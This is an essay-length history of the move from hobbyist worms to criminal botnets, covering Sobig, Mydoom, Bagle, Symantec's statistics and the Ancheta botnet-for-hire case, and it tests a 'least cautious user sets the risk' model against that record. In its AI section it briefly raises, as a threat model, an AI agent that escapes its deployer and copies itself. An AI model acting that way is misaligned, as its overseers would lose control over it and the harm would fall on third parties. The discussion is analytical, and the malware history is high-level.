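# The shift from hobbyist worms to profit-driven criminal botnets

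## Worms, botnets and the idea that the least cautious user sets the risk

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one person or group controls remotely. Criminals use botnets to send spam, commit fraud, knock websites offline and extort money from the owners. The techniques are older than this business, and until about 2003 much of the self-spreading software on the internet came from students and hobbyists who earned little or nothing from it. The antivirus company Kaspersky, in its online history of malicious software, dates the change to 2004, when people began writing most worms for illegal profit and only a small share were merely annoying.

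This history also interests people outside computer security, because a worm is an early example of software that someone releases to act without further orders. AI agents are a newer example. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes an agent as taking a user's broad goal, turning it into a plan and carrying it out by visiting websites, running code and editing files. A common worry is that such software will be only as safe as its most careless user makes it. One way to check that worry is to look at the record of worms and botnets, which spans more than twenty years.

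### The basic terms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A typical email worm arrives as an attachment that seems to come from a colleague. When the reader opens it, the program mails itself to everyone in the reader's address book, and some of those people open it too. The author doesn't have to do anything after sending the first few copies, and often has no way to stop it.

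A bot is a hijacked computer or other device that someone controls remotely. The word also refers to the program that makes this control possible. For example, a family PC that sends out pill advertisements all night, with little sign of it to the owners, is a bot. A program can be both a worm and a bot, because "worm" describes how it spreads and "bot" describes what it makes the machine do afterwards.

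A botnet is all the bots under one operator's command, which might be the PCs of a dentist in Leeds, a school in Ohio and twenty thousand other unconnected owners. *A Survey of Advances in Botnet Technologies* (Goodman, 2017) describes two benefits to the operator. One is computing power, since 5% of each machine's capacity adds up to a great deal over hundreds of thousands of machines. The other is a large supply of internet addresses. The traffic from a single powerful computer would all come from one address, which any network administrator can block.

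Bots regularly check a command server for orders, much as a phone checks a mail server for new messages, and carry out the orders they receive. In early botnets, every bot reported to a single server. This made the networks easy to build but also easy to shut down, because defenders only had to find and block that server. Operators later worked around this weakness, for example by having bots pass orders to one another.

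A denial-of-service attack floods a site with traffic from many machines until the site stops working. Suppose ten thousand bots repeatedly request the front page of a small online toy shop on the last Saturday before Christmas. Real customers get an error message and buy elsewhere. The shop cannot easily block the bots, because each request comes from an ordinary household's address and looks like a customer's.

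### The amateur period

The standard example from the amateur period is also the first worm to disrupt the internet on a large scale. On 2 November 1988, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell released a program that spread itself through two flaws in the Unix operating system. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), it reached an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and hampered the networks of universities, national laboratories and the military. It left the files on those machines intact, and Heckel calls it a prank that got out of control. Much of what followed over the next fifteen years was also the work of one person or a small group, had effects that everyone noticed, and earned little or no money. The first botnets fit this pattern too, and Goodman describes them as the work of network hobbyists who rarely did serious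 harm. Worms could do more damage. Sasser, a late example from April 2004, was written by an 18-year-old German student and, by Kaspersky's account, brought millions of computers to a standstill. Airlines postponed flights, a Finnish bank closed all 130 of its offices as a precaution, and a third of Taiwan's post offices stopped operating.

### The model and its arithmetic

To release a worm is to delegate. The author hands over to a program some choices that a person would otherwise make, such as which machine to attack next. Autonomy, in this sense, is how much software does without further human orders, whether in spreading, in choosing targets or in acting on them, and a delegator is any person or organisation that lets software act on its own. The worry about careless users then becomes a short argument, the least-cautious-delegator model:

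1. Many people have access to the technology.
2. Their caution varies, and a few have very little.
3. One release is enough to do harm.
4. So the least cautious person with access sets the risk, however careful everyone else is.

The premise about access has become more plausible over time. Goodman describes a market in which one person builds a botnet and another rents it, and in which designers sell ready-made kits to people who could never have written the software. The claim that one release is enough depends on the program spreading on its own, as the 1988 worm did when a single launch reached thousands of machines. The claim is weak for a spammer who must write each message and buy each address list, because the harm is roughly proportional to the effort.

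The model has a simple piece of arithmetic behind it. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of releasing something, and that they decide independently. The chance that one particular person holds back is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one person does not hold back is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

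If 10,000 people each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of releasing a worm, the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000, or about 99.3%, and the expected number of releases is five. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that a release can be very likely in a large group even when each member is unlikely to cause one. To bring the chance of a release below 10%, each person's chance would have to be almost fifty times lower, at about 1 in 95,000. Cutting the group to 1,000 people with the original individual chance would lower the chance of a release to 39%.

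In this calculation, though, all 10,000 people are equally likely to release something. It shows that a release becomes nearly certain when enough people have access, but not that the most reckless of them sets the risk. For that, the chances have to differ. Suppose that 9,990 of the people would never release anything and that each of the other ten has a 50% chance of doing so. The average chance is still 1 in 2,000, and the chance of at least one release rises slightly, to 99.9%. Stopping those ten would now remove the whole risk, while urging caution on the others would achieve nothing.

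It is also doubtful that would-be authors act independently, because a well-publicised arrest frightens many of them at once, just as an author posting a worm's code online tempts many of them.

A larger problem is that people use the formula to draw conclusions about harm, when it gives only the chance of a release. Kaspersky's history gives an example, also from 2004. Members of a group called 29A wrote a series of "concept" viruses, which demonstrated new ways of spreading and carried nothing destructive, and sent them straight to antivirus companies. One of these, Cabir, which spread between phones over Bluetooth, still turned up on phones in several countries. The formula counts Cabir and Sasser as one release each, although they differed in what they did once they arrived, how far they spread and how quickly defenders responded. Estimating damage requires further assumptions about those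 factors.

### Well-meaning people who misjudge

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), a philosophy paper, uses the same formula for a related problem. Several people can each take a step that would affect everyone, and all of them want only what is good for everyone. Each person's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error, and each goes ahead if their estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, most will see that it is. But the person with the highest estimate decides whether it happens, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of people.

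In the formula, *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value of the step is −1, each person goes wrong about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for sport in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done so earlier but had not.

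The student of 1988 fits this picture fairly well if his worm was a prank that went wrong, but a spammer does not fit it at all. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it and that self-interest plays no part. A person who rents out hijacked computers has usually judged correctly that he will gain and other people will lose. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in the position they describe hold back more than their own judgment suggests, and they calculate by how much. In one version of the model, where the true value is equally likely to be good or bad, each of two people should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. This is sensible advice for scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous result, but it is no use with someone who profits from the damage.

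A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, also objects to the paper's remedy, pointing to a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. This objection does not affect the paper's arithmetic, which shows only that someone will probably act. The paper assumes that the result is bad on balance.

### Capability, power and incentives

Another objection to the model concerns how organisations deploy technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They argue that people lose control only if growing capability turns into growing power and that power then escapes human direction. They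 accept that capability will keep growing but think people can prevent it from turning into power. They reason that an organisation gives a system access to consequential decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, and that a system that takes instructions too literally would fail long before then.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that incentives also favour well-controlled AI: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, the most conservative of the four companies they compare, leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the poor safety records helped cause the commercial failures.

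Four companies in one industry are thin evidence, and the essay itself includes a contrasting case. When a car hits someone, everybody knows whose car it was. The harm that social media does is much harder to trace to a product, and the authors concede that market forces have arguably not been enough there. They also list older industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, in which companies competed by neglecting safety while other people bore the cost, until regulation shifted it to the companies. A botnet is close to a pure case of shifting costs onto others. The operator uses other people's computers and electricity, and a victim who traces an attack finds another victim. A worm also bypasses a careful organisation's decision about how much power to hand over, because it takes whatever access it can get through unrepaired flaws without the owner's agreement.

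Narayanan and Kapoor treat deliberate misuse separately from accidents and leave out military AI. They also name cases in which their optimism about accidents might fail: an arms race, a company so large that its mistakes affect everyone, and an obscure deployer whose agent escapes and copies itself. In May 2026 they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb attacks. Their argument about incentives therefore applies to legitimate firms and leaves open whether criminals have their own reasons to be careful.

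The published statement closest to the idea that the least cautious user sets the risk is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative actors, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast people adopt AI. For instance, hospitals were slow to trust software that predicts sepsis, while 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. This is good evidence that institutional caution does not bind individuals, but it concerns the speed of adoption, and the doctors in the study were not obviously doing harm.

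### Three kinds of care

"Cautious" can mean at least three separate things when applied to people who write worms or run botnets. The police can influence only one of them, the care people take not to be caught. Kaspersky counts about a hundred arrests for various kinds of computer crime in 2004 and notes that Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for information on who wrote two worms. It suggests, while admitting that it can only guess, that such news put people off writing highly contagious software. It also gives a commercial reason, which is that slow infections of up to some tens of thousands of machines, which the operator can control, serve criminals better than epidemics of millions.

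Botnet operators try to keep infected machines working because they want to use them. A crashed computer can't send spam, and an owner whose computer has become unbearably slow will have it cleaned, so an operator may settle for 5% of a machine's capacity. The Sasser worm, by contrast, made some infected computers restart, which drew attention to it and would have ruined a business that depended on those computers.

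Care not to harm third parties covers the people whose computers the operator has taken over and those who receive the spam, lose the money or run the site under attack. Outsiders can easily confuse it with the other two kinds of care, because a quiet bot may barely affect its host computer while helping to rob a stranger in another country.

None of this distinguishes a professional from an amateur. The terms refer to motive. A professional writes or releases such software for income or on a state's orders, and an amateur does it out of curiosity or for attention. People who do it for income often have reasons to hide and to keep machines running, but not always. In late 2004 a program called Gpcode began encrypting people's files and demanding money to restore them, so its makers had reason to make the victim's computer useless. Amateurs also differed in how considerate they were. The student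 behind Sasser paralysed thousands of businesses, universities and government agencies for no reward, while the amateurs of 29A mailed their work to the companies best placed to stop it.

The distinction complicates the claim that the least cautious person sets the risk, since someone can be the most careful in one respect and the least careful in another. Police arrested the student who wrote Sasser in May 2004, within weeks of the worm's appearance. An operator who hides well and maintains his bots but cares nothing for strangers can go on much longer, and by the time anyone finds him he may have done more damage than the reckless student.

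## Sobig, Bagle and Mydoom: worms that built networks for spammers

Sobig filled inboxes around the world in the summer of 2003, and Bagle and Mydoom did the same early in 2004. Unlike earlier worms, they left behind a way to send spam through the computers they infected. This was usually a proxy, a small program that passes on traffic for someone else, so the mail appears to come from the owner of the infected PC.

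According to O'Reilly's *Viruses, Worms, and Spam*, proxies on strangers' machines hid a spammer's identity. By switching between them, a spammer could also send so little from each one that none was blacklisted as a spam source.

### The Sobig series

Six versions of Sobig appeared in eight months. The original arrived in early January 2003, when workers returned from their holidays to infected messages from big@boss.com (Fisher, 2003, *IT Braces for Next Worm*). Sobig.B followed on 18 May, Sobig.C on 31 May with a timing bug fixed, Sobig.D about two weeks later and Sobig.E on 25 June. Sobig.F, by far the largest, appeared on about 18 August.

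Sobig spread mainly through email attachments that people opened, though it could also copy itself into shared network folders. CERT/CC's *W32/Sobig.F Worm* (2003), a notice from an emergency response centre, lists subject lines such as "Your details" and "Wicked screensaver". Once someone opened the file, the worm used its own mail program to send itself, with a forged sender, to addresses it found in files on the computer. At the height of the outbreak, one email in ten carried it, according to Kaspersky's *Malware Trends in 2004* (2004).

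Sobig's author used the computers infected by one version to launch the next, an approach Kaspersky calls the "slow burn". *Sobig.F Is Fastest Spreading Virus Yet* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) reported that the email security firm MessageLabs had found each version spreading further than the last. The growth was uneven, though, and Fisher wrote that none of the first five versions had come anywhere near Sobig.F.

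Sobig's flood of mail drew much more attention than what the worm did afterwards. On 22 August 2003, Kletnieks (2003) warned fellow network operators in *Brace yourselves.. W32/Sobig-F about to mutate* that Sobig.E had erased itself, put in a password grabber and then installed a mail proxy for spammers. Some earlier versions had installed WinGate, a legitimate commercial proxy program, in a configuration that spammers could use. Because the mass mailing was temporary, an owner who noticed that the odd emails had stopped might have thought the trouble was over while the PC went on relaying spam.

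Kletnieks wrote because Sobig.F was due to fetch new instructions that day. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *SoBig Virus Update*, each copy checked the time against public internet clocks and would contact a preset list of computers between 19:00 and 22:00 UTC to download an update. The worm's author could change the list remotely, but only with a digitally signed message, so a rival without the key could not redirect the worm.

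Defenders cut off the hijacked servers before Sobig.F could download its update from them. IT World Canada's *Sobig lesson* credits police, internet providers, emergency response teams and security companies, and notes that the servers were in North America and South Korea, where the authorities could act. It remains unclear what the update would have done. Despite its refinements, Sobig.F had the same weakness as the early botnets, in that it relied on a short list of addresses that defenders could block.

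### Planned releases and an unknown author

Several features suggest that someone was working to a schedule. Each version stopped spreading after a set date, which for Sobig.F was 10 September. Chris Belthoff of the antivirus company Sophos, quoted in *The ABC's of the Sobig Virus* (Naraine, 2003), said that the versions came out one at a time and never overlapped. Earlier versions also contained parts of the self-updating feature. eWEEK's *SoBig.F Packs Few Design Surprises* reported that some experts saw all this as trial and error by professionals with a larger goal than flooding inboxes.

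Mikko Hypponen, head of antivirus research at the Finnish company F-Secure, and others guessed that the worm's author was writing each version on contract for spammers, and that the expiry date enforced the contract. But an expiry date is weak evidence of a customer, since Welchia, a 2003 worm that entered computers through a Windows flaw, also had one (Symantec, 2005).

Others in the industry doubted any link with spam. Chris Wraight, also of Sophos, told eWEEK that his company had seen no evidence of anyone using Sobig to send commercial spam. IT World Canada, however, reported that spammers had used the earlier versions. As late as December 2003, a column in the trade journal Virus Bulletin said only that people had "allegedly" written worms to open back doors for spammers. Belthoff expected a Sobig.G soon after 10 September, but none came. Microsoft didn't offer its $250,000 reward for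 information about the author until November, so the reward doesn't explain why no new version appeared in September.

The most detailed claim about who wrote Sobig comes from a 48-page paper that unnamed researchers published in November 2004. It attributed the worm to a Russian maker of bulk-mailing software or his development team, which he denied. Seltzer (2004) reviewed their case in *Who Wrote Sobig?*. Releases of the mailing program seemed to coincide with releases of Sobig, and some used features of the worm's newest version. The two programs shared long, identical sequences of machine instructions, including several that handled sending email. The maker also gave his subscribers a list of open proxies, and Sobig created open proxies.

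The timing and the motive are weak evidence that the program and Sobig shared an author, because anyone who sold spamming tools had good reason to study each new source of proxies. The accused man said the timing was a coincidence and that hijacked proxies had damaged his business. The identical code is stronger evidence, although one programmer may have copied from the other, or both may have used the same published code.

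Seltzer could not check any of the evidence. He thought the man's involvement would be hard to dispute if the facts were right, but because he detested the man for what he had admitted doing, he wanted the evidence scrutinised with extra care. He called for an antivirus or anti-spam firm to repeat the analysis and put its name to the result. Nobody has confirmed the attribution, so the case for calling Sobig's author a professional rests on what the worm did.

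### Bagle, Mydoom and Netsky

Other people were using the same method within months. Around New Year 2004, thousands of users of ICQ, an instant-messaging service, received a link to a website that held Mitglieder, a Trojan (a malicious program that doesn't copy itself). It got in through a flaw in Internet Explorer and secretly set up a proxy. Kaspersky thought the same programmers then wrote Bagle, which was in effect Mitglieder with the ability to spread by email, and whoever launched Bagle did so from machines that Mitglieder had already taken over.

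Mydoom followed early in the year and surpassed Sobig as the largest epidemic Kaspersky had seen. At one point it made up 10% of all email, according to F-Secure figures in Internet News' *Cyber Criminals Prove Elusive*. It opened a back door on each infected machine that let outsiders install other programs. F-Secure concluded that Bagle and Mydoom were both made to create spam proxies, and suspected that one group had written both because Mitglieder turned up in connection with each. That evidence is weak, because someone other than Mydoom's author could have installed Mitglieder through the back door, which Kaspersky said many copycat programs later used.

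Mydoom also flooded the website of SCO, a software company, and Kaspersky reported that the attack crashed the site for months. It is hard to see how this benefited a spammer. Mydoom's makers seem to have been less careful than Sobig's author about keeping control of the machines they infected, since other people could also use the back door. Both worms clogged other people's mail systems, and estimates of Sobig's damage ran to tens of millions of dollars.

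The main rival of the people behind Bagle and Mydoom was apparently an amateur. The teenage German student behind Sasser also admitted writing some versions of Netsky, a mass-mailing worm that deleted Mydoom and Bagle from the computers it reached. It removed the settings that started Bagle's proxy, which for a while undid some of the spammers' work. The Netsky and Bagle authors insulted each other inside their code and, at the height of the quarrel, released several new versions a day. Bagle and Mydoom were probably written for money and Netsky probably wasn't, but all three were much the same sort of worm, and their creators were competing for the same PCs.

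### How the industry described the change

Antivirus researchers were slow to notice that criminals were writing viruses. *Throwback Thursday* (Martin, 2015), a look back through the Virus Bulletin archives, dates the realisation almost exactly to February 2004, when Stuart Taylor wrote an opinion piece wondering whether criminals were taking up virus writing to commit fraud. Earlier malware had already hinted at this. Bugbear could steal credit card details in September 2002, and Mimail later used fake PayPal pages to trick people into entering theirs.

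By the end of 2004, the idea of hijacking computers for profit was commonplace. In iTnews' *More phishing attacks and bot networks likely in 2005*, Vincent Weafer of Symantec described a group willing to pay for hijacked machines. His colleague Kevin Hogan predicted in The Register's *The strange death of the mass mailing virus* that mass-mailing worms would become much rarer. He said they attracted too much attention for authors who now wanted to hide their programs, and no longer earned anyone technical prestige. Hogan also admitted that a forecast he had made the year before, about browser flaws, had been wrong.

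A year later, Bruce Schneier, whose company Counterpane monitored client networks for attacks, drew a sharper contrast in *The Hackers are Coming!* He wrote that hobbyists advertised their presence and were mostly unwilling to go to jail, while criminals were stealthier and accepted the risk of prison. Symantec's 2005 report suggested that successful prosecutions may have slowed the writing of traditional viruses, but if Schneier was right, arrests mainly discouraged amateurs, who were already easier to catch.

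### Symantec's counts

The fullest figures come from Symantec, which collected reports from more than 120 million computers and published a summary every six months. It graded malicious programs from one to five, giving higher grades to those that did more immediate damage and were harder to contain. Dean Turner, who edited the summaries, reported 32 category-three worms in 2004 and six in 2005, according to ASIS International's *Nostalgic for the Days of My Doom*.

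Other measures rose over the same period. The table draws on Symantec's 2005 report and its successor, Symantec (2006). The 36% for late 2003 comes from a company release in Scoop's *Symantec Notes Threat Rise To Confidential Info*, and the bot count for early 2004 comes from The Register.

| Symantec's measure | Late 2003 | Early 2004 | Late 2004 | Early 2005 | Late 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
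| Top 50 samples able to expose confidential data | 36% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 80%, leaving out Sober.X |
| Top 50 samples able to relay spam | – | 37% | 53% | 64% | – |
| Top 50 samples that downloaded adware | – | 0 | 1 | 7 | – |
| Bots seen per day | – | under 2,000, rising to over 30,000 | over 30,000 in late July, 4,348 in December | 10,352 | 9,163 |
| New Windows viruses and worms | 1,702 | 4,496 | 7,360 | 10,866 | 10,992 |

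The adware row has the smallest numbers but is probably the best evidence of motive. Adware shows unwanted advertisements. People who wrote programs such as the Lazar Trojan collected a fee each time their program installed adware, and there is little other reason to write such a program.

The percentages for confidential data and spam describe what a program could do, not whether anybody used it that way. A bot normally gives its operator full control of a machine, so it counts as exposing confidential data even if the operator only wants to send pill advertisements. Symantec attributed most of the rise in the confidential data row to the spread of bots, so the two rows overlap and shouldn't count as separate findings. The spam figures are also inconsistent. The text of the 2005 report gives 37% for early 2004, but the chart beside it gives 47%. The share rises either way, by 27 percentage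 points in a year if the text is right and by 17 if the chart is.

The rise from 4,348 to 10,352 bots a day was only a partial recovery. December 2004 was a low point after a collapse, and the higher figure is about a third of the previous July's level. Symantec found bots by looking for computers that scanned or attacked others in a coordinated way, and it acknowledged that this method could not find them all. It would have missed a bot that relayed spam without scanning. At about the same time, the Honeynet Project, a research group, said that as many as a million machines might belong to botnets. A daily count of active scanners and an estimate of all hijacked machines measure different things, but the gap between them is still a reason not to rely much on the exact numbers.

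Symantec, Kaspersky and F-Secure also sold protection against the threats they counted. Their customers are not a random sample of computers, and vendors' totals can differ widely. *Viruses Crowd Internet in 2004* (Gray, 2004) reported that, according to Sophos, the German student was allegedly responsible for more than half of the viruses that spread that year. By Symantec's count, his Sasser and Netsky worms made up 20% of the samples it received in 2004.

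Some support for this account comes from outside the vendors. Marcus Sachs directed the Internet Storm Center, where some 40 volunteers watched traffic to about 500,000 internet addresses. In a July 2005 interview for *Todays Hackers Code for Cash, Not Chaos* (Naraine, 2005), he said that attackers who had once wanted to prove a point by causing chaos now wanted to make money. He had seen no big worm since Sasser, more than a year before.

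### What did not change

Netsky.P, a worm from March 2004, was the most reported malicious program in the first half of 2005, as it had been in the previous half-year. A worm can circulate for years among computers that nobody cleans, long after its author has stopped, so Netsky.P's ranking is weaker evidence against the shift than it looks. By the spring of 2005, only two of the ten most reported programs were mass-mailing worms, and Trojans were the largest group.

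Sober.X is a better counterexample. This mass-mailing worm topped the list in the second half of 2005, ahead of Netsky.P. There were so many reports of it that the share of programs able to expose confidential data fell slightly. Symantec attributed the fall to Sober.X and excluded the worm to get the 80% in the table. That is reasonable for measuring what most authors were writing, but it removes the most conspicuous worm of the period from a series that readers were using to judge whether conspicuous worms were over.

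Netsky.P was less clearly an amateur worm than the story of the quarrel with Bagle suggests. Symantec found that it recorded account details for e-Gold, an internet payment service. Kaspersky says the student admitted to only some of the Netsky versions, but Sophos attributes Netsky.P to him. Either he had some interest in stealing money or someone else had adapted his worm.

F-Secure listed ten cases of police or court action in 2004, including cases against the people who wrote Sasser, Agobot and a Blaster variant, and against a member of the 29A group whom a Russian court sentenced in November. Hypponen said that nearly all the people arrested were "the hobbyists, teenagers — the easy ones", and that he would much rather see the police catch those who wrote viruses for money. Three Russians arrested over denial-of-service attacks may be an exception. Yet by F-Secure's analysis, three of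 the year's six major viruses (Bagle, Mydoom and Korgo, which grabbed banking details) served specific crimes.

Arrest records reflect who is easy to find. Hypponen described a virus that a group in Kuwait had aimed at a Russian factory. It fetched code from a server in Jordan, through a web address registered on an island off Africa, and then took orders over an American chat server belonging to CNN. Police could find a teenager at home far more easily. The arrests are therefore equally consistent with professionals already writing most of the serious malware and with there being few professionals. Because hardly any professionals were in custody in 2004, the evidence for their involvement rested on their programs.

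### Whether better defences ended the loud worms

The number of worms may instead have fallen from 32 to six because loud worms had stopped working. In that case, they would have declined even if nobody had learned to earn money from hijacked PCs.

In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large update to Windows XP. Until then, a worm such as Sasser could enter an unpatched PC simply because it was connected to the internet. By default, the update turned on a firewall, which refuses connections the owner did not ask for. The firewall blocked one of the two ports, or numbered entrances, that bots scanned most and restricted the other to machines on the same local network. CRN's *Symantec* reported that bot numbers fell steeply in the middle of that month, with a marked drop on 19 August. Symantec thought the update was a large part of the reason.

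A later Symantec test supports this. Between 16 November and 31 December 2005, the company connected newly installed computers to the internet and timed how long it took for someone to break in. Unpatched Windows XP Professional lasted an average of one hour and twelve seconds. No one broke into the computers running XP Professional with Service Pack 2, or fully patched versions of Windows XP and Windows 2000, during the test. Sachs also gave Microsoft much of the credit for the absence of big worms in the interview where he said attackers had moved on to money.

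The test measured attacks that need no help from the owner. Sobig, Bagle, Mydoom and most versions of Netsky needed someone to open the attachment, and a firewall doesn't stop that. Mail filtering is the relevant defence, and its record is mixed. Netsky started at category four, but Symantec downgraded it to two within two months as antivirus companies sent out updates and businesses repaired the flaws it used. However, the people who wrote Bagle and Netsky learned to lock their attachments with a password, given in the body of the email, so that scanners could not easily look inside. Others sent a link to an infected website, which got past filters that blocked suspicious attachments. In late 2005, Sober.X was still getting past enough filters to lead Symantec's list.

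Faster patching is a weaker explanation. In early 2005 software makers took an average of 54 days to fix a flaw after it became public, up from 49 in the previous half-year, while working attack code appeared after an average of six days. These averages cover many companies and may hide faster patching at Microsoft, but attackers also kept exploiting old flaws. In *Attack Trends*, Schneier (2005) reported that Counterpane was still seeing large numbers of attacks on the Windows service that Blaster had exploited in 2003. The attack made famous by the Slammer worm that same year was the most common one in five successive Symantec reports, although Symantec warned that forged addresses may have inflated its count.

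In late 2004 the gap between the announcement of a flaw and the first attack code widened from 5.8 to 6.4 days. Route Fifty's *Finally, some headway in the battle for Internet security?* (2005) presented this as good news. Alfred Huger of Symantec put it down to luck, but also told CRN that criminals might be keeping their attack code secret because they could make money from it, so less of it became public.

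The main problem with explaining the shift by better defences alone is that it began before the Windows update. Sobig was building proxies for spammers 18 months earlier. The share of malicious programs able to expose confidential data was already rising between late 2003 and early 2004, and the number of bots rose more than fifteenfold in the six months before the update. Bot numbers later more than doubled from their December low, and Symantec thought that operators had changed their methods to get round the new protection. Over the same months, phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords and card numbers, rose from about three million a day to 5.7 million.

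Defences explain well why worms that spread across the internet from PC to PC unaided nearly died out. Sachs had said that a newcomer might still want to make his name with a nuisance worm, and within weeks another network worm, Zotob, was troubling manufacturers and health companies. The profit motive better explains what people wrote instead. On its own it doesn't explain why worms became less conspicuous, since Sobig and Mydoom were built to make money for spammers and were about as conspicuous as any worms before them. Symantec suggested prosecutions as a further cause, but its figures can't separate the effects of defences, profit and prosecutions. The 2004 total also includes seven months before the update, so comparing whole years shows little about when the decline began.

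Symantec's counts of new Windows viruses and worms bear on the claim that the least cautious person sets the risk. It recorded 11,856 in 2004 and 21,858 in 2005. Almost all were variants of existing families, and many were copied from bots whose source code was public, so even a novice could make one. There was one category-three worm for every 370 or so new programs in 2004, but only one for every 3,600 in 2005. If the number of releases had decided the harm, 2005 should have been a much worse year for big worms. Many variants were tiny changes meant to slip past antivirus software, so they don't all represent decisions by different people. Even so, far more people could release a worm in 2005 than in 2003, and a careless release was much less likely to turn into another Sasser.

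## Bots for hire: the Ancheta case and extortion of gambling sites

Symantec's counts indicated roughly what bots could do, but not who paid for them or how much. A Los Angeles court case revealed some of this. On 8 May 2006 a federal judge sentenced Jeanson James Ancheta, a 21-year-old from Downey, California, to 57 months in prison for building networks of hijacked computers, selling access to them and installing adware on them. It was the longest known sentence for spreading computer viruses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Botherder" Dealt Record Prison Sentence for Selling and Spreading Malicious Computer Code* (2006).

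### A network built from shared code

Ancheta built his bot by modifying rxbot, one of several bots whose source code was easy to find online. Almost 1,000 new variants of such bots were appearing every month, according to *The Evolution of Malicious IRC Bots*, and well-known ones such as Agobot (also called Gaobot), Spybot and Phatbot shared code. In a presentation, the network security company Arbor Networks pointed out that some bots came with a graphical set-up screen, "no coding skills needed". It also noted that many small bugs in Spybot had disappeared between 2004 and 2006, which suggests that someone was maintaining it.

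Shared code also made new worms quicker to write. The Register's *Suspected bot master busted* (2005) gave the example of Zotob, bot software that someone had adapted to exploit a flaw in Windows 2000.

Ancheta's servers sent out code that scanned the internet for vulnerable computers and broke into them. Each new bot then joined a channel on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system of text chat rooms, and received orders there to scan for more machines with the same weakness. The software thus spread with little supervision, but people decided what the bots did after that and whom they targeted.

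### What he sold

In the summer of 2004 Ancheta advertised in a chat channel called #botz4sale. His price list started at 10,000 machines for four cents each and included advice on how many it would take to crash websites of various sizes, according to the FBI's *The Case of the "Zombie King"* (2006). According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Virus Broker Arrested for Selling Armies of Infected Computers* (2005), buyers also received a manual of commands and a copy of the code, and Ancheta set up and tested each network as part of the fee.

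He later admitted to more than 30 sales, which brought in a total of about $3,000. That averages less than $100 a sale, although his advertised minimum order would have cost $400. One customer paid $400 for 10,000 machines to relay spam, according to InformationWeek's *Suspected U.S. Botnet Controller Collared By FBI*, but most must have paid far less.

Adware paid much better than renting out bots. In August 2004 Ancheta teamed up with a Florida teenager known as SoBe, and they joined programs run by advertising companies that paid a commission for each installation. They put adware on more than 400,000 computers and earned over $107,000, of which about $60,000 went to Ancheta. They made roughly 27 cents a machine, nearly seven times the rental price, although Ancheta could rent out the same machine more than once. "It's easy like slicing cheese," he told SoBe. Three Dutchmen whom police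 accused of controlling more than 1.5 million computers had tried to collect commissions in the same way.

Ancheta was a professional by the definition used here, but he had some amateur habits. SoBe told The Register (*I Was A Teenage Bot Master*, 2008) that the two of them belonged to a group that broke into websites, defaced them and kept screenshots.

### How careful he was

To avoid detection, Ancheta varied the timing and pace of the adware installations, and when a hosting company noticed what one of his servers was doing, he switched his bots to another server. Prosecutors said this fooled the advertising companies, but one cut him off in January 2005 after noticing how many installations he was claiming, according to a spokesman for the company that later bought the advertiser. The spokesman had a reason to make the firm look vigilant.

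Because Ancheta sold to strangers, he had to advertise, and the FBI opened its investigation after seeing his price list. When undercover agents asked him for help with an attack, he boasted of making $1,000 in two weeks and sold them 2,000 bots. The FBI seized his computer in December 2004, but he stayed in business until it disabled his servers the following May. At the sentencing, the judge told him that his worst enemy was his "own intellectual arrogance".

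Like other botnet operators, Ancheta had reason to keep infected machines running, and he advised his buyers on maintaining their networks. He was much less careful about whose machines he infected, and his code damaged networks at a naval weapons centre and at the Defense Information Systems Agency. The judge ordered him to pay them about $15,000.

Another Californian, Christopher Maxwell, ran a similar business that did more harm. He and two accomplices made over $100,000 by spreading adware, according to Virus Bulletin's *Three years for botnet master* (2006). Their botnet damaged a Seattle hospital and hundreds of Defense Department computers, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced for "Botnet" Attack That Impacted Millions* (2006) records. The damage did nothing to help the adware business, and happened because the bots kept scanning and spreading wherever they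 could get in.

Ancheta showed no concern for the people his customers meant to attack. He admitted discussing the planned attacks and spam runs with buyers, working out how many bots each would need, and helping to test the bots.

### Extortion of gambling sites

One profitable use of a rented or home-made botnet was to extort businesses that depended on staying online. Online bookmakers were good targets because they took much of their money around a few big events, and some operated offshore with doubtful legal status and were reluctant to call the police.

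Extortion of gambling sites predates the large botnets. The Register's *DDoS protection racket targets online bookies* (2001) reported attempts against three bookmakers, which were attacked and then, as the attack eased, approached by a supposed "Internet security consultancy". Around the same time, BetCRIS, a betting site in Costa Rica, paid $500 after an attack because downtime would have cost far more, according to a CSO magazine article reposted as *100% Sign Up Sportsbook Bonus* (2009).

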